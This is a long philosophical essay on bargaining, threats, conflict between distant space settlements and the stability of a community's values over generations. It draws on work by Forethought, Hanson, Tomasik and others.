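Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each most wants to fill it with simulations of herself and doesn't care about simulations of anyone else. They all also value civilisations of happy people, but only a thousandth as much. Without an agreement, each fills her galaxy with copies of herself. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much, so she is a thousand times better off by her own standards.

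More generally, let *m* be the weight a person gives to the shared good, relative to 1 for her private good. If *N* people have one unit each, spending hers privately gives her a value of 1, and an agreement in which everyone contributes gives her *m* × *N*. The agreement is worth making only if *N* ≥ 1/*m*. In the settlement, suppose 3,000 people each give a weight of 1/100 to helping a stricken village across the mountains. Since 1/*m* is 100, pooling their spare steel is worth 30 times as much to each of them as spending it privately, even if each would rather spend her own on pumps, telescopes or a better kitchen. Forethought considers weights between a millionth and 1 quite plausible, which is another reason for its upper figure of a million powerholders.

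A maker who leaves the agreement keeps her steel and still sees the village saved, so everyone has a reason to let the others contribute. Researchers at Forethought had hoped that better technology would let people solve this problem with voluntary contracts, but found it surprisingly hard to solve. Someone might even change her own values so that she truthfully no longer cared about the village, and so avoid contributing. Social pressure works among hundreds or thousands of people, but probably not many more. The researchers therefore favour distributing power widely, together with a government that can tax. In one of their calculations, 10 billion people with a total of 100 trillion dollars spend nothing on the shared good if they act separately, and 99 trillion if they coordinate. A single ruler with the same tastes and all the money would also spend nothing on it.

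These figures depend on people valuing each additional unit of either good as much as the last. Some people seem instead to spend a fixed fraction of their income on each kind of good, so making the shared good cheaper wouldn't lead them to spend more on it. People can also share a bad preference, such as a wish to see wrongdoers suffer, and a well-coordinated community would then produce a great deal of suffering.

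A deal that serves everyone is particularly hard to reach when a community consists of a few large, uniform groups. Forethought mentions that some people may prefer to make a side deal about something only they value. If the settlement has three callings of 1,000 people, and each person gives a weight of 0.8 to her own calling's monuments and 0.11 to the village, a deal within her calling is worth 800 to her and a deal among all three is worth only 330. With ten callings of 300 people, the figures would be 240 and 330, and she would prefer the deal that serves the village. So a community that splits into many small moral groups may find it easier to serve what they all share than one that splits into a few large ones.

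### Threats

Bargaining can also involve threats. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over resources, which she will use for something he thinks worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably wish that Alice had never been there. In the earlier bargain over draught animals, by contrast, both callings preferred the result to having no dealings at all. A maker can sell the carers a real improvement if she already worked her animals hard for the sake of output, but it is extortion if she buys a herd in order to be paid for sparing it.

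A community could lose a lot to threats even if few people carried them out. Some harms take far fewer resources to cause than the benefits needed to make up for them, and on some moral views harms also count for more. Suppose a unit of steel spent on cruelty does ten times as much harm as a unit well spent does good. If people spend 5 per cent of their steel on carrying out threats and the rest well, the total value is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, compared with 1 if they had spent it all well. At 10 per cent, the total is 0.90 − 1.00 = −0.10.

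Threats also favour people with worse values. People with decent values are less likely to make threats and care about more things that others can threaten, so they may lose most of their resources even if no one ever hurts an animal. Differences in values make this worse, since a threat is easy to carry out only if the person making it doesn't care about what she threatens. A carer would find it painful to starve a herd, but a maker bred without sympathy for animals would lose only the price of the herd.

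The obvious remedy is for the assembly to outlaw cruelty, so that nobody can credibly threaten to commit it. But the law would have to protect things that only some members value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. They say they haven't studied threats closely and that little has been published on them, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to make them. But they think preventing threats deserves a large effort, even if it requires sacrifices.

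### Whether distance brings peace

All these remedies depend on a court or assembly that everybody can reach. Groups that settle far apart would have neither, though they would also have less reason to interfere with each other.

The philosopher Émile Torres expects groups with different values to fight. In a 2018 essay excerpted by Hot Air, an American political news site, Torres argues that natural selection and deliberate enhancement would turn scattered settlers into different species, with their own emotions, mental abilities and lifespans. They would also develop separate languages, religions and governments, and in time would struggle to understand one another's intentions. Some might doubt that the others were conscious, and so feel no obligation to spare them. In a related paper, Torres borrows from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without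 a common authority live in a state of war even when nobody is fighting. Torres argues that civilisations in space would be in the same position, always anxious about neighbours they could not understand or restrain.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies that Torres attributes to future beings the aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin that came from natural selection. He expects minds that no longer reproduce or compete as animals do to leave these motives behind. This is his least convincing point, because two groups can have reason to fight without any instinct for it if each wants the same thing and can't trust the other, as in the ore field example. Ćirković accepts that conflicting goals and ideologies could outlast biology, but he thinks it's up to Torres to show that they would lead to war.

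Ćirković's argument about logistics is much better. An army sent between stars would take years to arrive, and the defenders would know the ground and have all their forces there. If they were losing, they could destroy whatever the attackers had come for. Anybody who merely wanted more energy could get it from billions of undefended stars. A sect that wanted converts could send its message by radio far more easily than it could send soldiers, and Ćirković observes that religions today make more use of televangelists than of crusades. He also mocks Torres's suggestion of weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Tearing the Milky Way's stars apart would take perhaps 100 million years and as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns. But a weapon that could wreck one inhabited planet would be enough for Torres's argument, because it would keep the planet's neighbours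 anxious.

Ćirković adds that people would also diversify on Earth, where their enemies are within easy reach. Anyone who thinks diversity leads to war should therefore want to suppress it on Earth too, a conclusion he finds repugnant. He blames history's worst violence, from the wars of religion to Stalin's purges, on attempts to impose uniformity. He's right that the people seeking uniformity did the killing, but the violence required both existing differences and a wish to end them, and distance makes it harder to act on that wish.

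He also thinks, much as Carlsmith does, that goals favouring expansion would beat paperclip-like ones, which is little comfort to the expanders' neighbours.

Whether settlers trade or fight depends greatly on how far apart they live. Ćirković notes that messages within the solar system take minutes or hours, and that delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable to those of ancient empires, especially if people live longer. He expects some of the estrangement that Torres describes only when delays reach thousands of years or more. He may underestimate the estrangement that shorter interstellar delays could cause. A settlement 20 light years away waits 40 years for an answer, and by then the children it asked about have children of their own, perhaps with different temperaments.

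Separation removes some causes of conflict. Carers and makers on different worlds no longer share one supply of steel, outvote each other or put up with each other's noise. Each world can also preserve values that the others lose, and a narrow goal that takes over one world has to spread further to reach the others. But two worlds may still want the same unclaimed star, and either may fear that the other is preparing an attack. Carers who object to cruelty would also object just as much if it happened 20 light years away.

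Meanwhile, most ways to settle a dispute disappear. No court has authority over both worlds, inspectors arrive a generation late, and traders who will never meet again have little reputation to protect. Attack is also harder, so Ćirković may be right that open war would be rare. But the defensive advantage he describes protects territory, which a threat needn't involve. Alice can send Bob a message saying that she will torture animals on her own planet unless he transmits something valuable. Bob can't stop her if he can't reach her. He might refuse to listen, or make it known that he never gives in to threats, but she might still carry out the threat.

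Forethought discusses a way people might cooperate without any contact, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If a stranger reasons very much as you do, your decision to spend on something you both value is evidence that the stranger has decided the same. You also can't expect to free-ride, since deciding to hold back would be evidence that the stranger is holding back too. This kind of cooperation requires a disputed theory of rational choice, on which people should consider what their choices indicate as well as what they cause. It would also work less well between groups whose parents had bred them to think differently.

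Groups are probably most dangerous to each other when they live close enough to do harm but too far apart to keep watch. Forethought considers a destroyer most plausible if powerful people have scattered through space and one of them can prepare a catastrophe in secret. It expects the others to foresee this and demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system. The settlement's assembly could do the same with its explorers, asking them to carry instruments that send data home or to leave certain tools behind. It would have to settle the terms before they left, while it could still refuse them a ship.

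## What would keep a community's values on a stable path

An assembly that sets terms for departing explorers relies on later assemblies to enforce them. Forty years later, the people who wrote the terms may be dead, and their successors may see nothing wrong with what the explorers have become. Even a community that bargains well and restrains its fanatics can become one its founders would have hated if its governing values change gradually.

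### Four meanings of "stable"

Suppose the settlement's voters care enough about the sick and the young to give clinics and schools 60 per cent of the spare steel. Then a preacher persuades many of them that a full storehouse matters more, and the share falls to 40 per cent. Whether the settlement's values are stable depends on which of four meanings "stable" has.

Values are *fixed* if they never change, and the settlement's already have. They are *resilient* if they return after a disturbance. If the voters close half the remaining gap to 60 per cent each decade, the share goes from 40 to 50, then 55, then 57.5. Values are *bounded* if any changes stay within limits, say between 35 and 75 per cent. They are *reasoned* if they change only for reasons that earlier members would accept.

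The last meaning concerns why values moved. If doctors discovered that dirty water caused most of the settlement's illness, the clinics' share might fall permanently to 30 per cent, outside its bounds, to pay for pumps. The founders would have approved if they had known about the water. A fall from 60 to 58 per cent would stay within any sensible bounds, but it would still be drift if it happened because parents had bred their children to care less about the sick. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper about artificial systems that influence people, similarly distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in values, and advises against causing the illegitimate ones or blocking the legitimate ones. Locked-in values are fixed, resilient and bounded, but they fail this last test if good reasons for change turn up and nobody can act on them.

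The discovery about water changed only what people valued as a means. Freezing a community's terminal values and letting everything else change would make sense if people knew what their terminal values were, but most of us want company, fairness and good food without having worked out which we want for their own sake. Some people think a community should freeze them as soon as it can, because no fact can ever justify changing a terminal value. An assembly that tried this would freeze its members' current opinions about their terminal values, including the mistaken ones.

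The four positions need different kinds of stability.

| Position | What has to stay stable |
|---|---|
| Pass on present values closely | For Yudkowsky, the standard people use to revise their morals. For Hoel, bounds that keep people recognisably human. |
| Let descendants choose | Very little for Hanson, beyond wide bounds. Anyone who defends past changes because our ancestors would have come to accept them needs reasoned change. |
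| Welcome moral diversity | The mixture, which has to recover when a worthwhile way of life becomes rare. Each group's own values can move. |
| Allow difference under shared rules | The rules, which have to be resilient when power shifts and open to reasoned change, and enough sense of fairness in the members to uphold them. |

Hardly anyone needs all of a community's values to stay fixed.

### Why approval at each step isn't enough

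A community's values can drift far even if the people living at the time approve every change. If each generation accepts a change of one unit, ten generations can move the values ten units, to a point the first generation would have rejected.

*Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)* offers a simple model of how this happens. People with values *a* give every other possible set of values *b* a score, *f*(*a*, *b*), for how desirable it would be to adopt and keep. The scores depend on people's current values, so the landscape of scores changes shape as those values change.

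Suppose values lie along a line and

*f*(*a*, *b*) = −(*b* − *a* − 1)².

People at any point then most prefer the values one unit further along. They score their own values at −1 and the next ones at 0, so they move. After moving, they score their new values at −1 and their old ones at −4, so they are glad they moved. People therefore approve of each step they take, both before and after taking it. But the founders, at 0, score position 10 at −81, and they would rather stay at 0 than move anywhere beyond position 2.

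Asking people again after their values change catches some mistakes. In one of the post's examples, two meat-eaters would both like to become vegans, but only one would be glad of it later. This check fails across generations because each generation judges with the values it has just acquired.

Some landscapes contain stable points, where every small change looks worse to the people there. A community that reaches one will tend to stay, but that doesn't make it a good place, since a paperclip maximiser is at a stable point too. The post suggests that people might look for the stable point that seems best from where they are now, the one rated highest by the people who would live there, or some compromise. Self-approval seems a poor guide for specialised people, because a settlement whose members had all been bred to love pumps might rate itself higher than any society of doubters would.

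The model also leaves out how people's values changed. Abolishing slavery and brainwashing a population can look the same in it, because in both cases people approve afterward. The post acknowledges that telling them apart requires something beyond the model.

Slowing the process down doesn't fix it. Suppose the settlement's charter lets each generation move at most one unit from the average position of the previous three. If every generation moves as far as the charter allows, the pace settles at half a unit per generation, and the settlement travels ten units in about twenty generations instead of ten.

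A community also cannot count on its values to return on their own. If values varied along only one or two dimensions and changed by random steps on a grid, they would be certain to return to their starting point eventually. In three dimensions the chance of ever returning is about 34 per cent, and in eight it is about 7 per cent. Human values differ in far more than eight ways, so without something to pull them back they will probably drift away permanently, even if nobody pushes them in any direction.

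So somebody has to compare the present with the founders' values as well as with the previous generation's. As with the ancient Greeks, the test is whether the founders would have accepted each change on reflection, not how they would first have reacted. People can only guess at this, and their guesses become less reliable as more time passes. It is sensible to give the founders' descendants a duty to ask, but giving dead founders a veto would bind the settlement to any view they had refused to reconsider.

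Specialisation makes all this harder because the assembly partly creates the voters it answers to. If it decides which traits parents may choose, and the children of those choices elect the next assembly, it can satisfy the public either by doing what people want or by changing what they want. This could happen without anyone planning it, since an assembly that let parents choose a little more love of output each time voters asked for it would produce voters who kept asking for more.

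### Changes nobody can see yet

Gene editing can also start to shift a community's values before anyone's opinions change, if it alters only which future arguments people will find convincing. Carers and makers might go on agreeing about the clinics for years, and surveys of their opinions wouldn't detect the shift.

A parent has grounds to refuse a change to how she revises her views, even if it leaves every current value alone. She mostly trusts the process she uses now, and an arbitrary change is more likely to make it worse than better. But she can refuse only if she knows that somebody is making the change.

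The settlement could watch for changes in what people find convincing by keeping a collection of old arguments, good and bad, and recording which ones persuade each generation of twenty-year-olds. If the young agreed with their grandparents about every law but no longer found appeals to a stranger's pain persuasive, that would be an early warning. The test would take little effort, but it would miss differences that only new arguments would reveal, and some changes in what persuades people are improvements.

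A charter that fixes only broad principles, as the two-level view recommends, has a similar weakness. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson argues that people usually learn abstract values by watching others and inferring the principle behind what they do. Different people infer slightly different principles, so abstract values are copied less accurately than specific habits. A habit of visiting the sick on Thursdays is easy to pass on accurately, while "care for the vulnerable" may come to exclude the dying in one generation and include draught animals in another. Hanson grants that specific rules go out of date faster when the world changes quickly, so abstract principles may still be the better choice.

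The settlement could reduce the errors by teaching each principle together with old cases and the reasons people gave for their decisions, much as law students learn from judgments. That helps only as long as the children can still find those reasons convincing.

### Survival somewhere and stability overall

A value can disappear from most of a community without disappearing altogether. Suppose ten equally large groups live apart, and each independently has a 0.2 chance of keeping a certain value. The chance that at least one keeps it is

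1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Its expected share of the whole is still only 0.2, and the chance that more than half the groups keep it is less than 1 per cent. Someone who hopes that music will always exist somewhere can be fairly relaxed about this, but not someone who wants musicians to have a say in how the whole community uses its resources.

The calculation depends on the groups losing the value independently. Suppose there is an even chance that some shared cause, such as a gene clinic they all use, wipes it out everywhere. If each group otherwise has a 0.4 chance of keeping it, its chance overall is still 0.2. But the value now survives somewhere with a probability of only

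0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰) ≈ 0.50.

If the groups always keep or lose it together, the figure is 0.2, and having ten of them is no better than having one.

Contact between groups has mixed effects. A group that has forgotten how to nurse the dying can relearn it from a neighbour, but the roads and schools that connect them can also spread whatever made the first group forget. Living around different stars would make groups more independent than any law could. But that may come too late, because parents could transform their descendants within a few generations, and settling other stars would take much longer.

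The same calculation applies to bad values. If each of ten groups has a 0.2 chance of coming to enjoy cruelty, the chance that at least one does is again 0.89. Independence therefore preserves rare evils as well as it preserves rare goods. It appeals most to people who think losing something good is worse than allowing a cruel enclave, and least to people whose main concern is that nobody suffers.

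A community can also misjudge its stability by watching only its individual members. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) shows how, using a simulation in which three language models played about 1,200 characters based on respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international poll. In nearly 3,900 conversations, the characters discussed matters such as the retirement age and water limits for farmers. Another model then judged whether each character's values were more traditional or secular, and whether they centred on survival or self-expression.

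Only 2 to 6 per cent of the characters changed their values after their first two conversations, by the stricter of two measures. But the population's mix of values ended up far from the one the researchers assigned. Characters who combined traditional and survival values were meant to be 10 per cent of the population, but made up 18 to 39 per cent by the end, depending on the model.

More than half the characters in this simulation failed to express their assigned values from the start. Much of the shift had therefore happened before the researchers began measuring drift, so the result doesn't show small individual changes adding up. We can also learn very little about people from it, because the characters had about six conversations each, a model did the judging, and Atif and colleagues don't claim that the simulation matches the way human values develop. It is more useful as a warning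 about measurement. If the settlement tested only whether adults kept their values, it could record almost no drift while its children failed to acquire those values.

### Hanson's case for variety and selection

Hanson thinks trying to keep a single culture steady may be the wrong approach. He says cultures stayed healthy in the past because there were many of them and the ones that went wrong disappeared.

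*Our Big Oops* compares keeping a community's values on a stable path to keeping a car on the road. A driver can cope with a fast car or a winding road, but the car will crash if the speed, the bends and the delays in steering all get worse together. Similarly, a set of cultures needs enough variety and selection to offset the pace of change in its surroundings and the drift within each culture. *Our Big Oops* argues that this balance held three hundred years ago but has since failed, because change has sped up while variety and selection have declined.

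Hanson thinks tools and business practices still improve quickly because firms and individuals can try new ones by themselves. He worries about norms that nobody can easily change alone. He considers falling fertility the clearest sign of trouble, and suspects that rising mental illness and overspending on medicine and education may be others. He thinks some of the drift is random and some is a return to inclinations that farming cultures had worked hard to suppress.

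He adds in *Pay Pariah Cults?* that changes that help each culture may harm the whole set of cultures. A culture usually becomes better adapted by moving closer to the world average, but as more cultures do so, they leave less variety for selection to work on, as the Price equation implies.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that if insular religious groups replaced today's liberal societies, selection would seem to be working properly, so it's unclear from whose point of view the drift is supposed to be bad. Hanson answers in the comments that people value things about their own culture that would vanish with it. He says Romans who loved their culture should have wanted to stop a Christian one from replacing it. He also expects the fall of a global culture to do widespread damage.

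That answer rests on attachment to present values, so it can't show that selection leads to better ones. Another commenter suggests that, whatever its values, a culture without variety and selection may accumulate faults and get worse at achieving what it cares about. Even a settlement made up entirely of carers might become bad at caring if no clinic ever had to compete with a better one.

This is a good argument for letting clinics compete, but a weaker one for letting whole cultures die, because the cultures that last may not be the kindest. Hanson acknowledges that breaking the world into many insular groups would slow innovation, and that bringing back poverty, war and disease would have "obviously severe costs". He isn't confident that either would work.

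He would rather steer culture deliberately. In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, he proposes that a large community choose its goals and then adopt the policies that betting markets predict will best achieve them. Perhaps 30 per cent of the weight would go to a distant goal, such as the date when a million people live in space. People could hold such a goal sacred, and a collapse would delay it. The remaining weight would go to ordinary goals like peace, income and leisure. He suggests that people learn to do this with companies first.

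Hanson reports that attempts to change a company's culture take about five years and fail two thirds of the time, even though chief executives have far more control over their staff than a government has over citizens. He believes corporate cultures stay good on average mainly because new firms keep replacing old ones. One reader suggested a simpler explanation for the decline of leading firms, which is that they were partly lucky to begin with.

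A sacred goal also has risks. The makers might consider a million people in space a success regardless of how those people lived. Giving most of the weight to ordinary wellbeing limits this risk, but somebody still has to measure wellbeing, which is harder than counting pumps.

### What safeguards cost and how they fail

The settlement could adopt several safeguards before anyone learns how to steer a culture. Each would slow some kinds of change, but all have drawbacks.

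The assembly could limit how fast any calling grows. Small differences in growth eventually shift a whole community, so a modest limit could have a large effect over centuries. But it would interfere with decisions about having children, which people resent for good reason, and Assadi's argument about competition suggests that a settlement with ambitious neighbours might lose ground to them if it restrained itself. Makers could evade the limit by registering their children as carers. A limit on every kind of growth would also have held back the abolitionists as well as the fanatics. The assembly would do better to restrict copying and breeding for a fixed goal, and leave people free to persuade one another.

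Exit rights are easier to provide. They let a dissatisfied carer leave without having to win an argument first, and they give the assembly a reason to treat her well. But the people who leave are often the ones who would have resisted a bad change. Suppose 60 of 100 voters support the clinics and 40 would rather close them. If 30 discouraged supporters move away, the remaining 70 will vote 40 to 30 for closure. The settlement will have changed direction even though nobody changed their mind and each person who left made a reasonable choice. Letting people who move away keep their votes for some years would reduce this problem, but it would give power to people who no longer live with the results.

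A rule that important changes must pass two votes, twenty years apart, works well against fads. If a fad has a one in five chance of winning a majority at any given time, and the two votes are independent, it has only a 1 in 25 chance of passing both. The rule does little to stop a steady trend, which will still have its majority at the second vote. But the settlement would also have to live with any newly recognised injustice for another twenty years. Slavery would have lasted a generation longer under such a rule. It therefore makes sense to require the delay for changes that people couldn't reverse, such as removing a capacity from all future children, and to let them repeal a cruel law immediately.

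Keeping records is the easiest safeguard. Each calling could keep its own copy of what past members valued, what they argued about and what surprised them, so that no group could quietly rewrite history. Without these records, nobody could seriously try to judge whether the founders would have accepted a change. But records can't enforce anything. Later readers may find the old reasons quaint, or reinterpret them to justify whatever people already want to do. Some of the more candid records would also invade people's privacy.

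Dispersed power can stop a change that records would only reveal, though it is slow and may let one calling block a good reform. It can also fail without anyone breaking a rule, if the people who hold power think alike. In *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Hanson recalls thinking that directing global change would require a world government, which he feared would become corrupt and unaccountable. He now observes that policies have converged strongly around the world without one, because the elites who set them share a culture and talk to each other. Likewise, the three callings' separate courts may all reach the same opinion if their judges went to the same school. Separate schools would help, but the callings would understand each other somewhat less.

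Some of these safeguards are more urgent than others. Keeping records and making permanent changes difficult would place little burden on the settlement and would help under nearly any view of how its values should develop. Limiting growth would require a much firmer belief that a particular goal is dangerous.

### Whether anyone can hold values fixed

All of these measures slow change or make it easier to see. Some people would like to stop it, but it isn't clear that anyone could. Brian Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* gives reasons on both sides, mostly about artificial minds.

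Anyone who cares about the future has a reason to protect her own goals, as the paperclip maximiser does. Humans have tried to preserve their goals with marriage vows and company charters, but they can't copy themselves exactly or restore an earlier state of mind. Digital minds might be able to do both. Stable goals could also prevail in the end simply because they last. Tomasik compares goals to a golf ball that rolls at random until it drops into a hole, where it stays unless something knocks it out.

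He still leans towards thinking that preserving a community's values is hard. Values emerge from the dealings of many people and institutions, so nobody can guard them in one place, and they shift as the membership changes. Minds that are easy to edit may also drift faster than brains, at least until someone makes a determined effort to prevent it.

Self-improvement is a further problem, because a mind that keeps redesigning itself could damage its goals each time. If each revision carries an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of damage, the goals have about a 37 per cent chance of staying intact through 1,000 revisions, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance through 10,000. Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's answer that such a mind would have to prove each change correct before making it, but doubts that this is feasible for minds that learn in messy ways. Ordinary parents can't prove such things about their children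 either.

Tomasik also discusses an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the distribution of values might stabilize without anyone enforcing it. If machines adopted their owners' values and most income came from investments, someone with 10 per cent of the world's wealth could expect her values to keep 10 per cent of the influence. Tomasik objects that investments differ in luck and that wars and revolutions redistribute property, often deliberately. Christiano accepts that the share would be constant only in expectation. This is a weak kind of stability, because if the owners kept making fair bets with one another until a single winner remained, someone who began with a tenth of the wealth would always have an expected share of a tenth, but would have a one in ten chance of finishing with everything and would otherwise finish with nothing.

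Tomasik's broadest reason for expecting values to drift is that the present is unlikely to be special. It would be surprising if, of all the creatures that have lived on Earth, the humans of this century were the ones whose values lasted. He imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails have been getting longer and concludes that they always will. People who expect compassion to keep growing forever may be making the same mistake.

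But those earlier creatures couldn't edit their offspring or live for a million years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists several developments that could have extremely lasting effects, including the first immortal people, the widespread design of new beings, and institutions enforced by advanced artificial intelligence. MacAskill considers these developments fairly likely within our lifetimes. If a generation that acquires such powers is in an unusual position, the long history of drift before it is weaker evidence about what comes next. Tomasik may still be right that values will change a great deal before anyone can make them permanent, in which case the values that last could be alien to us.

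### Whether the power to fix values is worse than drift

Suppose a community's values drift, and each century turns out well or badly with equal probability, regardless of the century before. About half of all centuries will then be good. If the community instead fixed its values in a randomly chosen century, the centuries afterwards would be either all good or all bad, with equal probability. The expected number of good centuries is the same whether the community fixes its values or lets them drift.

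The case for staying open to change depends on whether people find it easier to leave a bad state than a good one. If a community has a 50 per cent chance of leaving a bad state each century and a 25 per cent chance of leaving a good one, it will spend two thirds of its time in good states in the long run. With the chances reversed, it will spend only a third of its time in good states. So people need to learn from their mistakes at least a little more often than they forget what they got right. Mowshowitz would probably expect them to, but Hanson has less basis for expecting it because he thinks reasons do little to move people.

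People would make a community's values permanent when they thought things were going well, but slaveholders would have thought the same about their own society.

Letting values drift also requires no special powers, whereas fixing them would require constantly monitoring what people want and correcting those who start to want something else. Tomasik observes that totalitarian states have enforced conformity with moderate but fleeting success, and that a digital society might do it more permanently by monitoring everyone and editing out the impulse to rebel. Even if the first people to hold this power had excellent values, a usurper could later seize it. A community that lets its values drift can still have values imposed on it permanently if one group becomes strong enough, and refusing to build the means of control doesn't prevent this if a neighbour builds them.

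The settlement's assembly needs some power over how values change to enforce the limit on what parents may fix in their children, but it doesn't have to decide what any child should conclude. Outsiders could check whether the assembly abuses this narrower power by asking whether grown children of every calling, including those the assembly favours, sometimes change their minds.
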